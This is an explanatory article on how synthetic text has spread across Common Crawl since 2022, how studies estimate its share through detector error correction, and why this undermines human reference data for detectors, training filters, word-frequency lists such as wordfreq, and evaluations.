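# Synthetic text on the web and the loss of a clean human reference

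## What a human reference is and which tools depend on one

Synthetic text is writing that a language model has generated or substantially rewritten. It has spread across the public web since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Visokay, Pan and colleagues estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) that by August 2026 about 24 percent of crawlable pages contained some. This is a problem for developers because many of the programs they use to build language models, test them and recognise their output compare a text with a body of writing they assume is human. That assumption was fairly safe before 2022, at least for English, and few people had reason to check it.

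### From a web crawl to a training corpus

A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given the string "so long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. The units are actually tokens, which are words or parts of words, though most tokens in English are whole words. To produce text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the string and repeats the process.

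The probabilities come from pretraining, the first stage of training. The model predicts each token in an enormous body of text, the pretraining corpus, from the tokens before it. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the network to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Later stages train the model to follow instructions, give the kind of answer people prefer and work through problems with checkable solutions, but the probabilities the finished model assigns to sentences still depend heavily on the pretraining corpus.

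Most training text for language models comes from the web. The main source for open models is Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that publishes a snapshot of the public web roughly every month, each with billions of pages. Jurafsky and Martin point out that how closed models are trained is mostly unknown.

A web crawl needs heavy processing before it becomes a training corpus. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe this process unusually fully in *Olmo 3*, because the Allen Institute for AI, where they work, publishes its models together with the training data. They began with 104 Common Crawl snapshots reaching to the end of 2024, which held 252.6 billion documents. After extracting the text, they used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, very short or very long documents, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, and pages that a language identifier did not classify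 as English. That left 38.8 billion documents. They then removed exact copies, which made up two thirds of the remaining documents, followed by near-copies and long passages that recur across pages, such as headers and footers. This left 9.7 billion documents, about 4 percent of the original number. A small classifier scored each document for quality, and the team included the best pages up to seven times and dropped the worst. Web pages made up 76 percent of the resulting training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens.

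None of these steps tests whether a person wrote the page, and one makes that slightly harder to determine. The team kept the most recent capture from each cluster of near-copies, so if a site owner used a chatbot to lightly edit an old article, the pipeline could well keep the edited version and discard the original.

### What counts as normal text

A reference distribution is the pattern of text that a tool treats as normal and compares new text with. It covers which words, styles and topics occur, and how often. Any body of writing can supply one. Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *N-gram Language Models* compares two very simple language models, one trained on the works of Shakespeare and the other on 40 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. Both produce text that resembles English, but their outputs share no sentences and almost no short phrases, and a model trained on one source would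 be nearly useless for predicting text from the other. Neither source is wrong, but what counts as normal depends on which one is chosen as the reference.

A clean reference is a reference distribution known to come from human writers. In practice this nearly always means text captured before 2022.

The usual measure of how far a text departs from a reference is perplexity. For a text of N tokens to which a model gives the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, it is the exponential of minus the mean log probability:

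perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

Suppose a model assigns four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.693, −1.386, −0.693 and −1.386, which average −1.040, so the perplexity is exp(1.040), or about 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1.

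Perplexity depends on both the text and the reference model used to score it. *N-gram Language Models* gives a toy example in which the text is "red red red red blue". A model trained on equal amounts of red, blue and green gives it a perplexity of 3, while one trained mostly on red gives it about 1.89.

In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) trained small language models on Wikipedia in 48 languages and used them to score pages from Common Crawl. They took lower perplexity to mean that a page was closer to Wikipedia. Treating that closeness as quality requires a further assumption. When they sorted the pages of each language into three equal parts by score, journalism and other well-written prose landed in the best third, but some valid text landed in the worst, such as conversational blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon. Wenzek and colleagues noticed this and did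 not delete any pages based on the score.

### Counting a detector's errors

A detector is a program that estimates whether a person or a model wrote a text. Two rates measure its performance. Sensitivity is the share of synthetic texts that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags (statisticians often report specificity instead, which is one minus the false-positive rate). Both differ from prevalence, which is the true share of synthetic texts in the collection.

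Suppose that 200 of 1,000 English web pages are synthetic, and that a detector has the error rates Visokay and colleagues measured for Open Pangram, which is openly available. Its sensitivity was about 0.72 on a benchmark of labelled texts, and its false-positive rate was 4.5 percent on English-only web pages from before 2022.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic pages | 144 | 56 | 200 |
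| Human pages | 36 | 764 | 800 |
| All pages | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 18 percent of the pages, close to the true 20 percent, but mostly by luck, since the 56 misses and the 36 false alarms partly cancel. If only 20 of the 1,000 pages were synthetic, the same detector would flag about 14 of them along with 44 human pages, and its 58 flags would overstate the prevalence almost threefold. Even in the table, one flagged page in five was written by a person.

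Anyone who knows both rates can work backwards from the flags to the prevalence:

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With the numbers above this is (0.18 − 0.045) / (0.72 − 0.045), or 0.20, as it should be. But the rates are hard to know. Visokay and colleagues set the detector's threshold to wrongly flag 1 percent of the human text in a benchmark, but on real web pages it wrongly flagged 4.5 percent. Using 1 percent in the formula would give an estimate of 24 percent instead of 20. So even measuring how much text is synthetic requires a sample of human text that resembles the pages under study.

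### Where human text enters the tools

Four kinds of tool depend on a human reference:

- Detectors usually learn from pairs. As Ren, Raghavan and Garg describe in *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), developers collect human text from before 2022, have a language model rewrite it, and train a classifier to tell the two apart.
- Perplexity filters score web pages with a model trained on a trusted collection, such as Wikipedia, and favour the pages which that model predicts well. The trusted collection is the human text.
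- Quality classifiers are small models that decide which web pages enter a pretraining corpus. Human text enters as the examples of good writing from which they learn, or human judgment enters through the people who rated the examples.
- Evaluation tools measure how well a model predicts a set of texts or answers that people wrote, or how closely its output matches them.

The boundaries between these tools are loose. Some detectors work by perplexity and need no labelled examples, but they still need a threshold for how low a score counts as suspicious, and Visokay and colleagues also used human text to set theirs. Evaluation also affects training. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different mixtures of topics and sources, and scored each by how well it predicted the reference answers to a set of test questions, some of them written by people. They used these scores to work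 out which mixture should do best, then built the full corpus to match, with a far larger share of science and software than the web has. A fault in the reference answers would therefore affect the next model's training data as well as its score.

### Three ways a reference fails

A sample of human writing can include unlabeled synthetic text. For example, a travel company might collect 10,000 hotel reviews in 2025 as its sample of human writing, when a chatbot wrote 3,000 of them. A detector trained on that sample would learn from 3,000 chatbot reviews labeled as human, and would tend to classify similar reviews as human. The company may never notice if it tests the detector on reviews held back from the same collection, because the test would contain the same labeling error.

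Human writing changes over time, so a reference can become outdated even if it contains no synthetic text. A school might train a detector on pupils' essays from 2015 to 2019, all written by humans. By 2026, its pupils have read a lot of chatbot prose and picked up some of its habits, and they write about things nobody had heard of in 2019. The detector could then flag an essay that a pupil wrote entirely herself. Human writing also changes without the influence of chatbots. Ren and colleagues trained an existing statistical estimator on scientific abstracts from 2010, and it estimated that models had written 15.1 percent of the sentences in abstracts from 2020, when the true share must have been close to zero.

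A model's judgments can also become the standard for ranking human writing. Suppose a library wants to rank a million magazine articles, all printed before 2000, by how well written they are. It has a chatbot grade 5,000 of them and trains a small classifier to imitate the grades. The collection contains no synthetic text, but the ranking still reproduces the chatbot's scoring, which might put a wry and digressive essay near the bottom.

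That last arrangement is common, and developers choose it openly. For *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3, a language model from Meta, score 460,000 web pages for educational value. They trained a classifier on most of the scores and tested it against the rest, treating Llama's scores as the correct answers. Ettinger and colleagues trained their quality classifier partly on WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with a chatbot, so a chatbot wrote much of the text used as examples of good pages. Whether this is a failure depends on the purpose. Penedo and colleagues wanted models that do better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and they got them. But someone who uses the same scores to measure what human readers value no longer has a human reference, and has no sign that it is missing.

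An archive from before 2022 keeps out unlabelled synthetic text, but it represents current writing less well every year. Newer text is more representative, but people may not have written it. Ren and colleagues expect that getting recent, verified human text may require paying writers and finding a way to ensure they do not use a model. No archive, old or new, helps much where a model does the grading, because that problem requires human judges.

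### Leaked test questions and deliberate synthetic data

Data contamination is one of two other problems that sound similar. Test questions leak into the training data, and a model scores well because it has already seen them. This spoils the test even if humans wrote all the leaked questions. Contamination is also easier to search for than synthetic text. Ettinger and colleagues had the exact wording of their test questions, so they could look for matching runs of words in the data for a later stage of training. They found entire test or validation sets inside public datasets. Removing the matches lowered some scores considerably and left others unchanged. On one set of school mathematics problems, which had leaked completely, the model did better after the removal. No such search is possible for synthetic text on the web, because nobody has a list of everything that models have written.

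The other is synthetic data that developers deliberately make and label as synthetic. In that same later stage of training, about 57.5 billion of the 100 billion tokens came from sources that Ettinger and colleagues mark as synthetic, including mathematical web pages rewritten by another model and question-and-answer pairs generated from Wikipedia passages. Training over many generations on earlier models' output can make models worse, which is called model collapse, but developers who know which text is synthetic can test it and control how much of it they use. The team tested each source with short training runs on a mix of the new data and ordinary web pages. They kept one set of rewritten mathematics pages, which raised the score on a mathematics test by 18.5 points, and left out four parts of another synthetic collection that did worse than natural text. The 4.5 trillion tokens of web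 pages in the pretraining mix have no such label, although the crawls behind them continue for two years after ChatGPT's release.

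## Common Crawl from 2019 to 2026: how much of the web is synthetic

Common Crawl keeps no record of who or what wrote a page, so researchers estimate its synthetic share by sampling pages and running a detector on them. Visokay and colleagues did this with more than five million pages and published the results in October 2026. They estimated that 23.6 percent of pages were synthetic in August 2026, up from roughly 2 percent at the end of 2021. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

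Other groups have published figures from 10 to 50 percent for what sounds like the same quantity. Much of the spread arises because some studies count all pages and others only new ones, and because some report raw detector flags and others corrected estimates. One gap between two studies is harder to explain, because both used the same detector.

### Sampling five million pages

The sample covers all 71 crawls that Common Crawl published between January 2019 and August 2026. From each crawl, the team selected up to 20,000 domains (registered site names, such as wordpress.org) and then picked pages at random within each domain, which gave about 72,000 pages per crawl.

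A simple random sample would contain few pages from the best-connected sites, so the team first sorted the domains into six tiers by PageRank, which scores a domain highly if many other high-scoring domains link to it. The team included all of the roughly 900 domains in the top tier, among them those of WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union. The lowest tier holds 90 percent of all domains. The two lowest tiers consist of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The team then weighted each kind of page by how common it is in the full crawl, so the extra pages from well-connected sites do not distort the overall figure.

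A page counted only if a program that strips out menus and other boilerplate recovered at least 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words. About 58 percent of captures passed. Much of social media is missing because Common Crawl cannot reach pages behind logins or on sites that block its crawler. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* notes that some paywalled publishers block it too. People presumably wrote most of those publishers' articles, so the synthetic share may be somewhat higher in the crawl than on the web as a whole.

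A page counts as synthetic if a language model generated or revised its text. On a benchmark of essays co-written by people and a model, Open Pangram, the main detector, flagged at least a quarter of the documents in which the model had written less than a quarter of the text. The 24 percent estimate is therefore a share of pages, and the share of words written by models may differ. But longer pages were more likely to be synthetic, with an estimate of 30.2 percent for pages of 300 words or more, about twice that for pages under 150 words.

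### Turning flags into a prevalence

Open Pangram, a classifier trained on labelled examples, scored every page. A second detector, Binoculars, scored only pages with some English. It uses perplexity and caught little on real web pages.

The correction that turns a flagged share into a prevalence comes from adding up the correct flags and the false alarms. Write p for the prevalence, s for the sensitivity, f for the false-positive rate and q for the flagged share. Then:

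q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives (q − f) / (s − f). The result depends heavily on the two error rates, as three calculations from the same flagged share show:

| Flagged share | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.725 | 4.5% | 22.8% |
| 20% | 0.725 | 9% | 17.3% |
| 20% | 0.899 | 4.5% | 18.1% |

Both sensitivities in the table were measured by running Open Pangram on fully generated English text. Its sensitivity was 0.899 when the team included a benchmark that Open Pangram's developers had used to train it, and 0.725 when the team excluded that benchmark. Including it would have lowered the estimated prevalence by about a fifth.

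To measure the false-positive rate, the team used pages from 30 control crawls captured before January 2022, when language models had produced very little of the web, and assumed that people had written them. To check this assumption, they ran Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the same company, on 20,100 of the pages. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 of these. Pangram 4 flagged two, neither of them among the 1,593. The stronger detector should have caught many of the 1,593 if they contained machine text, so Open Pangram's flags were almost certainly errors.

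Visokay and colleagues produced the published estimates with a larger statistical model built on the same equation, which estimates the prevalence and both error rates together. In the model, the prevalence and the false-positive rate can differ by language, page length, centrality and domain ending, while the sensitivity can differ only between English and other languages. The interval around the 23.6 percent estimate, 22.9 to 24.4 percent, reflects uncertainty in the error rates.

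### Why a 1 percent error rate became 4.5 and 28.5 percent

At its English threshold, Open Pangram had a false alarm rate of 1 percent on benchmark texts, 4.5 percent on English-only control pages and 28.5 percent on bilingual ones. A threshold gives a predictable error rate only on text similar to the text used to set it. Benchmark texts are mostly clean prose, while text extracted from a web page can include scraps of the surrounding site. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a study of whole sites, traced some of its false alarms to such scraps. On an HP shopping site, for example, the extraction program had left disclaimer footers in the text. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram's false alarms cluster within domains, which suggests that the templates of particular sites trigger them and that one template can cause false alarms on every page of a large site.

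Open Pangram flagged 28.5 percent of the bilingual control pages. Common Crawl's language tags describe the whole captured page, so a page can count as bilingual because of its menu or footer. The team scored these pages with the English threshold, which they had not set on mixed text, and they offer no further explanation for the high rate. It seems specific to this detector, since Binoculars flagged only 2.8 percent of the bilingual control pages. No single average rate would have worked. If Open Pangram flagged 20 percent of the bilingual pages in a later crawl, correcting with the 28.5 percent rate would give a negative prevalence, while applying the English-only rate would count thousands of errors as synthetic pages.

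False positive rates also vary among English-only pages. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 5.2 percent of .com pages but 2.2 percent of .edu pages. It wrongly flagged 7.9 percent of pages in the most central tier but under 3 percent in the two least central. Raw flags would therefore make central sites look more synthetic than they are. The 4.5 percent average is also too high for a typical page, because the sample overrepresents central sites. Weighting the tiers by their share of all pages lowers the average to about 3 percent.

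### No control crawls after 2021

The control crawls measure the detector's false-positive rate on the web up to 2021. Each later crawl gives a new flagged share but no new set of pages known to be written by people, so it cannot show whether that rate has changed. Suppose the detector has a sensitivity of 0.725 and flags 25 percent of pages in a later crawl. If the false-positive rate is still 4.5 percent, the prevalence of synthetic pages is 30 percent. If the rate has risen to 12 percent, because people now write more like chatbots or site builders have introduced new templates, the prevalence is 21 percent.

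Visokay and colleagues had to assume how the error rates changed over time. They allowed a single shift, at the start of 2022, and set limits on its likely size. The August 2026 estimate stayed between 22.3 and 24.2 percent under reasonable changes to those limits and to other details of the model. A version with no shift gave 27.7 percent but fitted the flags much worse.

In a pilot on a smaller sample, the team let the false-positive rate change gradually from crawl to crawl instead of shifting once. The August 2026 estimate then ranged from 9 to 22 percent, depending on how freely the rate could change, and estimated prevalence declined towards the end of the series. The team could not tell from the data whether this model or the single-shift model was better. So the acceleration from 4.6 to 8.1 points a year also depends on assuming a single shift. The narrow interval around 23.6 percent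 covers only the uncertainty that remains under that assumption, so it greatly understates the uncertainty about how much of the web is synthetic.

The low end of that range is hard to believe, though. For English-only pages the main estimate is 32.8 percent. If the true figure were 15 percent, Open Pangram would have to be wrongly flagging about a fifth of all human pages in English, several times its rate before 2022. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, ran both Open Pangram and a commercial version, Pangram 3.3, on 62,370 English pages from seven crawls. The two gave reasonably close totals and the same upward trend, although the commercial version flagged very few pages from before ChatGPT. If the rise were mostly false alarms, both detectors would have had to go wrong in the same way at the same time.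 That is possible but unlikely, even though they come from one company and tend to miss the same texts.

The estimate could also be too low. In some groups of English pages, Visokay and colleagues' fitted sensitivity exceeded the fitted false-positive rate by 0.97, so sensitivity must have been at least 0.97 before the shift, and it was still above 0.9 afterwards. The benchmarks had suggested 0.725. If that figure were right for the web of 2026, the same number of flagged pages would imply that about 42 percent of English-only pages were synthetic. Even 0.725 may be too high, because much of the synthetic text in those benchmarks came from 2023 models.

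The 2 percent estimate for December 2021 is probably residual detector error, since hardly any pages were synthetic then.

### Where the synthetic pages are

The differences between groups of pages are more secure than the overall level. Under every version of the model that allowed a shift and let prevalence change over time, synthetic text was most common on the least central sites and rarest on .edu and .gov. The main estimates for August 2026 are:

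| Group of pages | Share with synthetic text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Most central tier | 11.6% |
| Least central tier | 27.5% |

The two least central tiers hold 70.5 percent of pages and account for 78.8 percent of the growth in synthetic text since the end of 2021. Nearly all of their contribution came from synthetic text becoming more common within those tiers. The tiers also differ in language, page length and domain ending, any of which could have produced the pattern. Recalculating the figures as if every tier had the same mix barely changed the range, which runs from 11.1 percent in the most central tier to 26.7 percent in the least central.

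The reason may be financial. A study by He and Govindan classified sites by purpose and found a clear financial incentive, such as a service for sale or advertising, on 79.6 percent of the mostly synthetic sites, against 59.9 percent of the others. Plumbers, restoration firms and clinics use language models to fill out sites that would otherwise have little more than contact details and an appointment form. Personal and organisational sites were rarely synthetic. One cluster of 18 sites shared a single advertising account and had published over 290,000 posts between them. Each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, under a fictitious author with a generated portrait.

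The synthetic share of English-only pages was 0.6 percentage points higher than that of pages without English in February 2023, and 15.8 points higher by August 2026. The size of this gap is less certain than its direction, because Open Pangram detected only about a third of the synthetic benchmark texts in other languages, and the estimate for pages without English ranged from 13.3 to 18.4 percent across versions of the model.

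The synthetic share of pages on government and university sites started rising late and grew slowly. Since December 2021 it has risen by 4.0 percentage points on .gov and 4.9 on .edu, compared with 27.1 on .com. These sites are a reasonable place to start for a developer who wants recent text with few synthetic pages, but they make up a small part of the web and don't represent the range of human writing.

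### New pages and the whole web

A crawl captures pages from last week together with pages from 2005, and the old pages are human-written unless someone has since rewritten them. Studies of new pages therefore find higher shares of synthetic text than studies of whole crawls.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, drew monthly samples from the Internet Archive between August 2022 and May 2025, using the earliest capture of each page. They took the longest paragraph from each English page, discarded paragraphs under 100 words, and ran the commercial detector Pangram v3 on the rest. By mid-2025, it classed about 35 percent as generated or assisted by AI. They did not correct this figure for the detector's errors. Pangram v3 made no mistakes on texts of more than 50 words in their own tests, but they used only 20 synthetic and 20 human samples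 for each range of lengths.

Pew Research Center also arrived at 35 percent, for English pages in the July 2026 crawl with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. The match with Dolezal and colleagues gives limited support to either estimate, because theirs describes pages that first appeared around mid-2025, while Pew's pools everything published over more than three and a half years. Also, only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date in their code, so the dated pages may not resemble the rest.

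The highest figure comes from Graphite, a marketing firm that helps companies get found through search engines and chatbots. For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, Graphite selected 55,400 English articles and listicles from Common Crawl, all with at least 100 words and a publication date between January 2020 and March 2026. It ran three commercial detectors and averaged the results. An article counted as synthetic if the detectors judged it mostly synthetic. The synthetic share reached 36 percent within a year of ChatGPT's release and 49.6 percent in early 2025, and has stayed close to 50 percent since.

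Graphite has a commercial interest in the subject, but it describes its checks in some detail. On 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT, the detectors wrongly flagged 1.4 to 1.8 percent as AI-generated. On 6,000 articles that Graphite generated with three recent models, they missed 2 percent or less on average. Graphite made all of those articles in the same simple way, by having a model expand a 100-word summary, so the miss rate could well be higher for AI-generated articles that a person has then edited.

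He and Govindan counted sites instead of pages. They took 117,069 English sites from Common Crawl, ran Binoculars on 15 pages from each, and trained a simple classifier to decide from the spread of scores whether the site was mostly synthetic. Pooling the pages helps because a detector's occasional errors on single pages tend to average out. On sites of known origin, the method wrongly flagged 0.12 percent of the human ones. Mostly synthetic sites made up 2.0 percent of those that first appeared in the archive in late 2022. The share rose to 25.0 percent for sites that first appeared in the first half of 2025, then dropped, and was 20.9 percent for those from the first half of 2026. Across all the sites in the sample, it was 7.3 percent.

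The drop is probably not real. In September 2026, He and Govindan built 67 sites with the latest version of a commercial site builder, and their method missed all of them. It also missed every test site they made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, so they treat their figures as lower bounds. A commercial Pangram detector identified all 67 sites, but using it to classify 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for their method.

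The same failure to detect text from new models may partly explain Graphite's plateau, though commercial detectors seem to be much better at detecting such text. Graphite guesses that marketers cut back on synthetic articles after finding that they do poorly in search.

The synthetic share of the whole web can keep rising after the share among new articles levels off, because old pages take years to become a minority. If a web of 1,000 human pages gains 200 pages a year, half of them synthetic, and loses none, its synthetic share is 8.3 percent after one year, 14.3 percent after two and 18.8 percent after three. But the yearly increases in the share shrink in this example, while Visokay and colleagues found that they grew, so old pages can't fully explain their finding. Their sample includes product pages, service descriptions and other kinds of text that Graphite left out, and these may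 still be turning synthetic at a growing rate.

Established sites are changing too. He and Govindan examined 34,172 sites that had several pages dated before ChatGPT and several after. On 14 percent of these sites, the later pages scored clearly more machine-like. When they shuffled the dates at random, only about 1 percent of sites showed such a change. The remaining doubt, also present in the pilot, is that the detector's errors may have grown, which would make the acceleration partly an illusion.

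Dolezal and colleagues also found that synthetic pages resembled one another in meaning more than human pages did, with an average similarity score 33 percent higher. Their average score for positive sentiment was about double that of human pages. A reference drawn from the web of 2025 would therefore be more cheerful and less varied in content than one from 2021. The team found no significant link between the monthly share of synthetic text and factual errors or uniformity of style, but with 33 monthly samples they could have missed a modest effect. Most of the Americans they surveyed believe that both problems exist.

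### Pew's 10 percent against 32.8 percent

The studies so far look compatible once their units are clear:

| Study | What it counts | Date | Share | Corrected for detector errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with at least 500 characters of text | August 2026 | 23.6% | Yes |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | August 2026 | 32.8% | Yes |
| Pew Research Center | English pages | July 2026 | 10% | No |
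| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% | No |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages | Mid-2025 | 35% | No |
| Graphite | New English articles, if mostly synthetic | Early 2026 | 50% | No |
| He and Govindan | New English sites, if mostly synthetic | Early 2026 | 20.9% | No |

The second and third rows are harder to reconcile. Both come from Open Pangram and describe the whole stock of English pages in Common Crawl, a month apart, but one figure is more than three times the other.

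Correcting for detector errors does little to close the gap. Pew's researchers randomly sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls and reported the share that the detector flagged. It flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, so its false-positive rate is roughly 1 percent. With that rate and a sensitivity of 0.725, Pew's 10 percent becomes 12.6 percent after correction. Visokay and colleagues' fitted error rates imply that Open Pangram flagged about a third of their English-only pages before any correction.

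The choice of pages explains more of the difference. Visokay and colleagues excluded the 42 percent of captures with too little text, while Pew describes no minimum length. If none of the excluded pages contained synthetic text, the synthetic share would fall from 32.8 percent of eligible pages to 19 percent of all English captures. If Pew's sample included pages that mix English with another language, the comparable figure would fall further, to about 16 percent.

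The two teams also gave the detector different text. Pew used Common Crawl's plain-text version of each page, which drops code and images but keeps menus, cookie notices and footers. A synthetic article surrounded by ordinary menu text may well get a lower score than the article alone.

The studies also chose their thresholds differently. Open Pangram gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and Pew counted a page as synthetic if it scored at least 0.2, a cut-off chosen to match the results of the commercial Pangram 3.3. The two detectors then agreed on 96 percent of pages, but any two detectors that rarely flag anything will agree on most pages. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61. Visokay and colleagues based their threshold on benchmark errors instead, and it seems to have flagged pages more readily in practice.

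To reconcile the figures, Visokay and colleagues estimate that, without text extraction, their detector would flag roughly 13 to 19 percent of all English captures. Pew's result of 10 percent lies below this range, although they describe the range as bracketing it. A gap of 3 to 9 percentage points remains unexplained.

In the control period, before 2022, Visokay and colleagues' procedure wrongly flagged about 3 percent of typical English-only pages, or a little under 2 percent if the excluded pages would have drawn no flags. Pew's wrongly flagged about 1 percent. Pew's procedure therefore seems to have flagged around half as many pages as theirs both before and after ChatGPT, so the gap between their results may come more from the threshold and the menu text than from any disagreement about how the web has changed. This arithmetic is rough, and neither team reports running the same set of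 pages through both procedures, which would test the explanation.

In early 2026 Pew found signs of AI on 9.4 percent of .com pages, 4.6 percent of .org pages and about 1 percent of .edu and .gov pages. Visokay and colleagues' estimates follow the same order.

Probably between 10 and 20 percent of English web pages contain synthetic text. The higher estimate is more relevant for training corpora, because developers discard pages with very little text before training.

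### The forecast of 90 percent

These measurements are far below an earlier, widely circulated forecast. Europol's *Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes from the European Union's police agency, cited experts who thought that as much as 90 percent of online content might be synthetic by 2026. Axios compared this forecast with Graphite's first study in 2025, which found that about half of new articles were written by machines.

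The forecast covered all media that AI had generated or manipulated, including images, audio and video, which none of the studies above measured. Europol's footnote credits the forecast to Nina Schick's book *Deepfakes*, published in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. For text, even the highest estimate is about half of new articles. If the share of all pages kept growing by 8.1 points a year, it would reach 90 percent in late 2034.

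## wordfreq: a record of human word use that stops in 2021

Knowing what share of web pages is synthetic is not enough to predict how a reference built from those pages would change. The effect is easiest to see in a list of words and how often people use them, which is the simplest kind of reference. Robyn Speer's *wordfreq* is a free Python library that gives word frequencies in over 40 languages. Its figures describe language up to about 2021, and Speer announced in 2024 that she would not update them again.

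### How the list combined its sources

Speer took her counts from Wikipedia, subtitles, news, books, web pages, Twitter and Reddit, plus a Chinese word list of unknown origin. English has seven of these sources, and every language has at least three. For each word, she calculated a frequency in each source, dropped the highest and the lowest, and averaged the rest, a method she compares to the scoring in Olympic figure skating. She then rescaled the list so the frequencies add up to 1.

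Suppose the seven English sources give a word 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 uses per million, where the 5 comes from the web and the 4 from Twitter. wordfreq drops the lowest and highest figures and averages the rest, which gives 2.8. If chatbots push the web figure to 40, the average is still 2.8, because the 40 is dropped. If they push the Twitter figure to 40 as well, only one of the two is dropped, and the average rises to 10. So the rule protects the list against one odd source, but not against a change that reaches several.

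### Why Speer stopped

*Why wordfreq will not be updated* gives generative AI as the first reason, with Speer writing, "I don't think anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans." Her example is "delve", which ChatGPT used so heavily that the word's overall frequency rose about tenfold, according to an analysis she cites.

She also lost two of her sources. Twitter, now X, no longer offers its raw data, and Reddit sells its archives at a price that she says only OpenAI will pay. Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has 'polluted the data'* dates the end of free access at Twitter to February 2023 and the first restrictions at Reddit to April 2023. Losing Twitter would have been enough to end the updates for some languages. The Indonesian, Malay and Slovenian lists draw only on Wikipedia, subtitles and Twitter. wordfreq drops the highest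 and lowest estimates for each word and averages the rest, so without Twitter these lists would have no estimates left to average.

Speer's last reason for stopping was a personal one, that she did not want to work on anything that could benefit generative AI or be confused with it. People now tend to assume that anyone collecting large amounts of text is training generative AI, so she might well have stopped even if the web had stayed free of synthetic text.

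### What a list rebuilt today would record

Pew Research Center counted some typical habits of language models in its sample of English web pages, using only pages published after ChatGPT's release:

| Uses per 10,000 words | Early 2023 | Early 2024 | Early 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.79 | 5.32 | 6.30 | 11.19 |
| Oxford commas | 34.04 | 46.25 | 48.35 | 55.51 |
| Typical model vocabulary | 11.94 | 25.66 | 24.79 | 26.02 |
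| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.87 | 1.90 | 2.52 | 2.36 |

The vocabulary row adds up 27 words and phrases. Pew Research Center's list includes rare words such as "tapestry" and "delve", but also ordinary ones such as "key", "essential" and "significant".

wordfreq counts words, so a new edition would miss the dashes and commas, but it would register the vocabulary easily. It stores frequencies on a logarithmic scale on which a tenfold increase adds 1, in steps of 0.01. The rise from 11.94 to 26.02 is an increase of 0.34, or 34 steps. In a list built from a whole crawl the change would be smaller, because older pages would dilute it.

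The habits changed at different times. The vocabulary more than doubled within a year and then levelled off, although the share of synthetic pages kept growing. Em dash use hardly changed until 2025 and then nearly doubled in a year. A rebuilt list would therefore reflect whichever models people were using at the time.

The size of the first jump is uncertain, because few pages in the early 2023 crawls can have been both new and marked with a date. Pew gives no counts for pages from before ChatGPT, and its figures mix human and synthetic pages, so they can't show how much of the increase comes from people changing their own writing.

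### The excess-vocabulary method

Researchers who study scientific writing have turned the same kind of change into a measurement. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, took their method from studies of excess deaths during the COVID pandemic, which compared the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They used 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained each word. They then projected that share from 2021 and 2022 to 2024:

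expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

If a word appeared in 1.0 percent of abstracts in 2021 and 1.1 percent in 2022, its expected share in 2024 would be 1.3 percent. If its actual share was 2.0 percent, the excess would be 0.7 percentage points. For words that were becoming rarer, the team kept the expected share at its 2022 level, which makes the excess smaller and the estimate more conservative.

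"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. More common words had smaller ratios but larger gaps. For example, the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. In 2024, 454 words passed the team's threshold for excess use, compared with a pandemic peak of 190 in 2021. Kobak and colleagues sorted the words by hand into subject words and style words, without seeing which year each came from. Nearly all the pandemic words, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir", were subject words. In 2024, 379 of the 454 were style words, mostly verbs.

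If nothing except language models changed how often authors used "potential", at least 5.2 percent of abstracts went through a model. The true share would be higher, because some abstracts that went through a model don't contain the word and others would have contained it anyway. To get a higher minimum, the team counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. A set of 291 rarer style words gave an excess of 13.6 percentage points, and a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "within", gave 13.4. The team averaged the two figures and concluded that authors had used a model on at least 13.5 percent of the 2024 abstracts.

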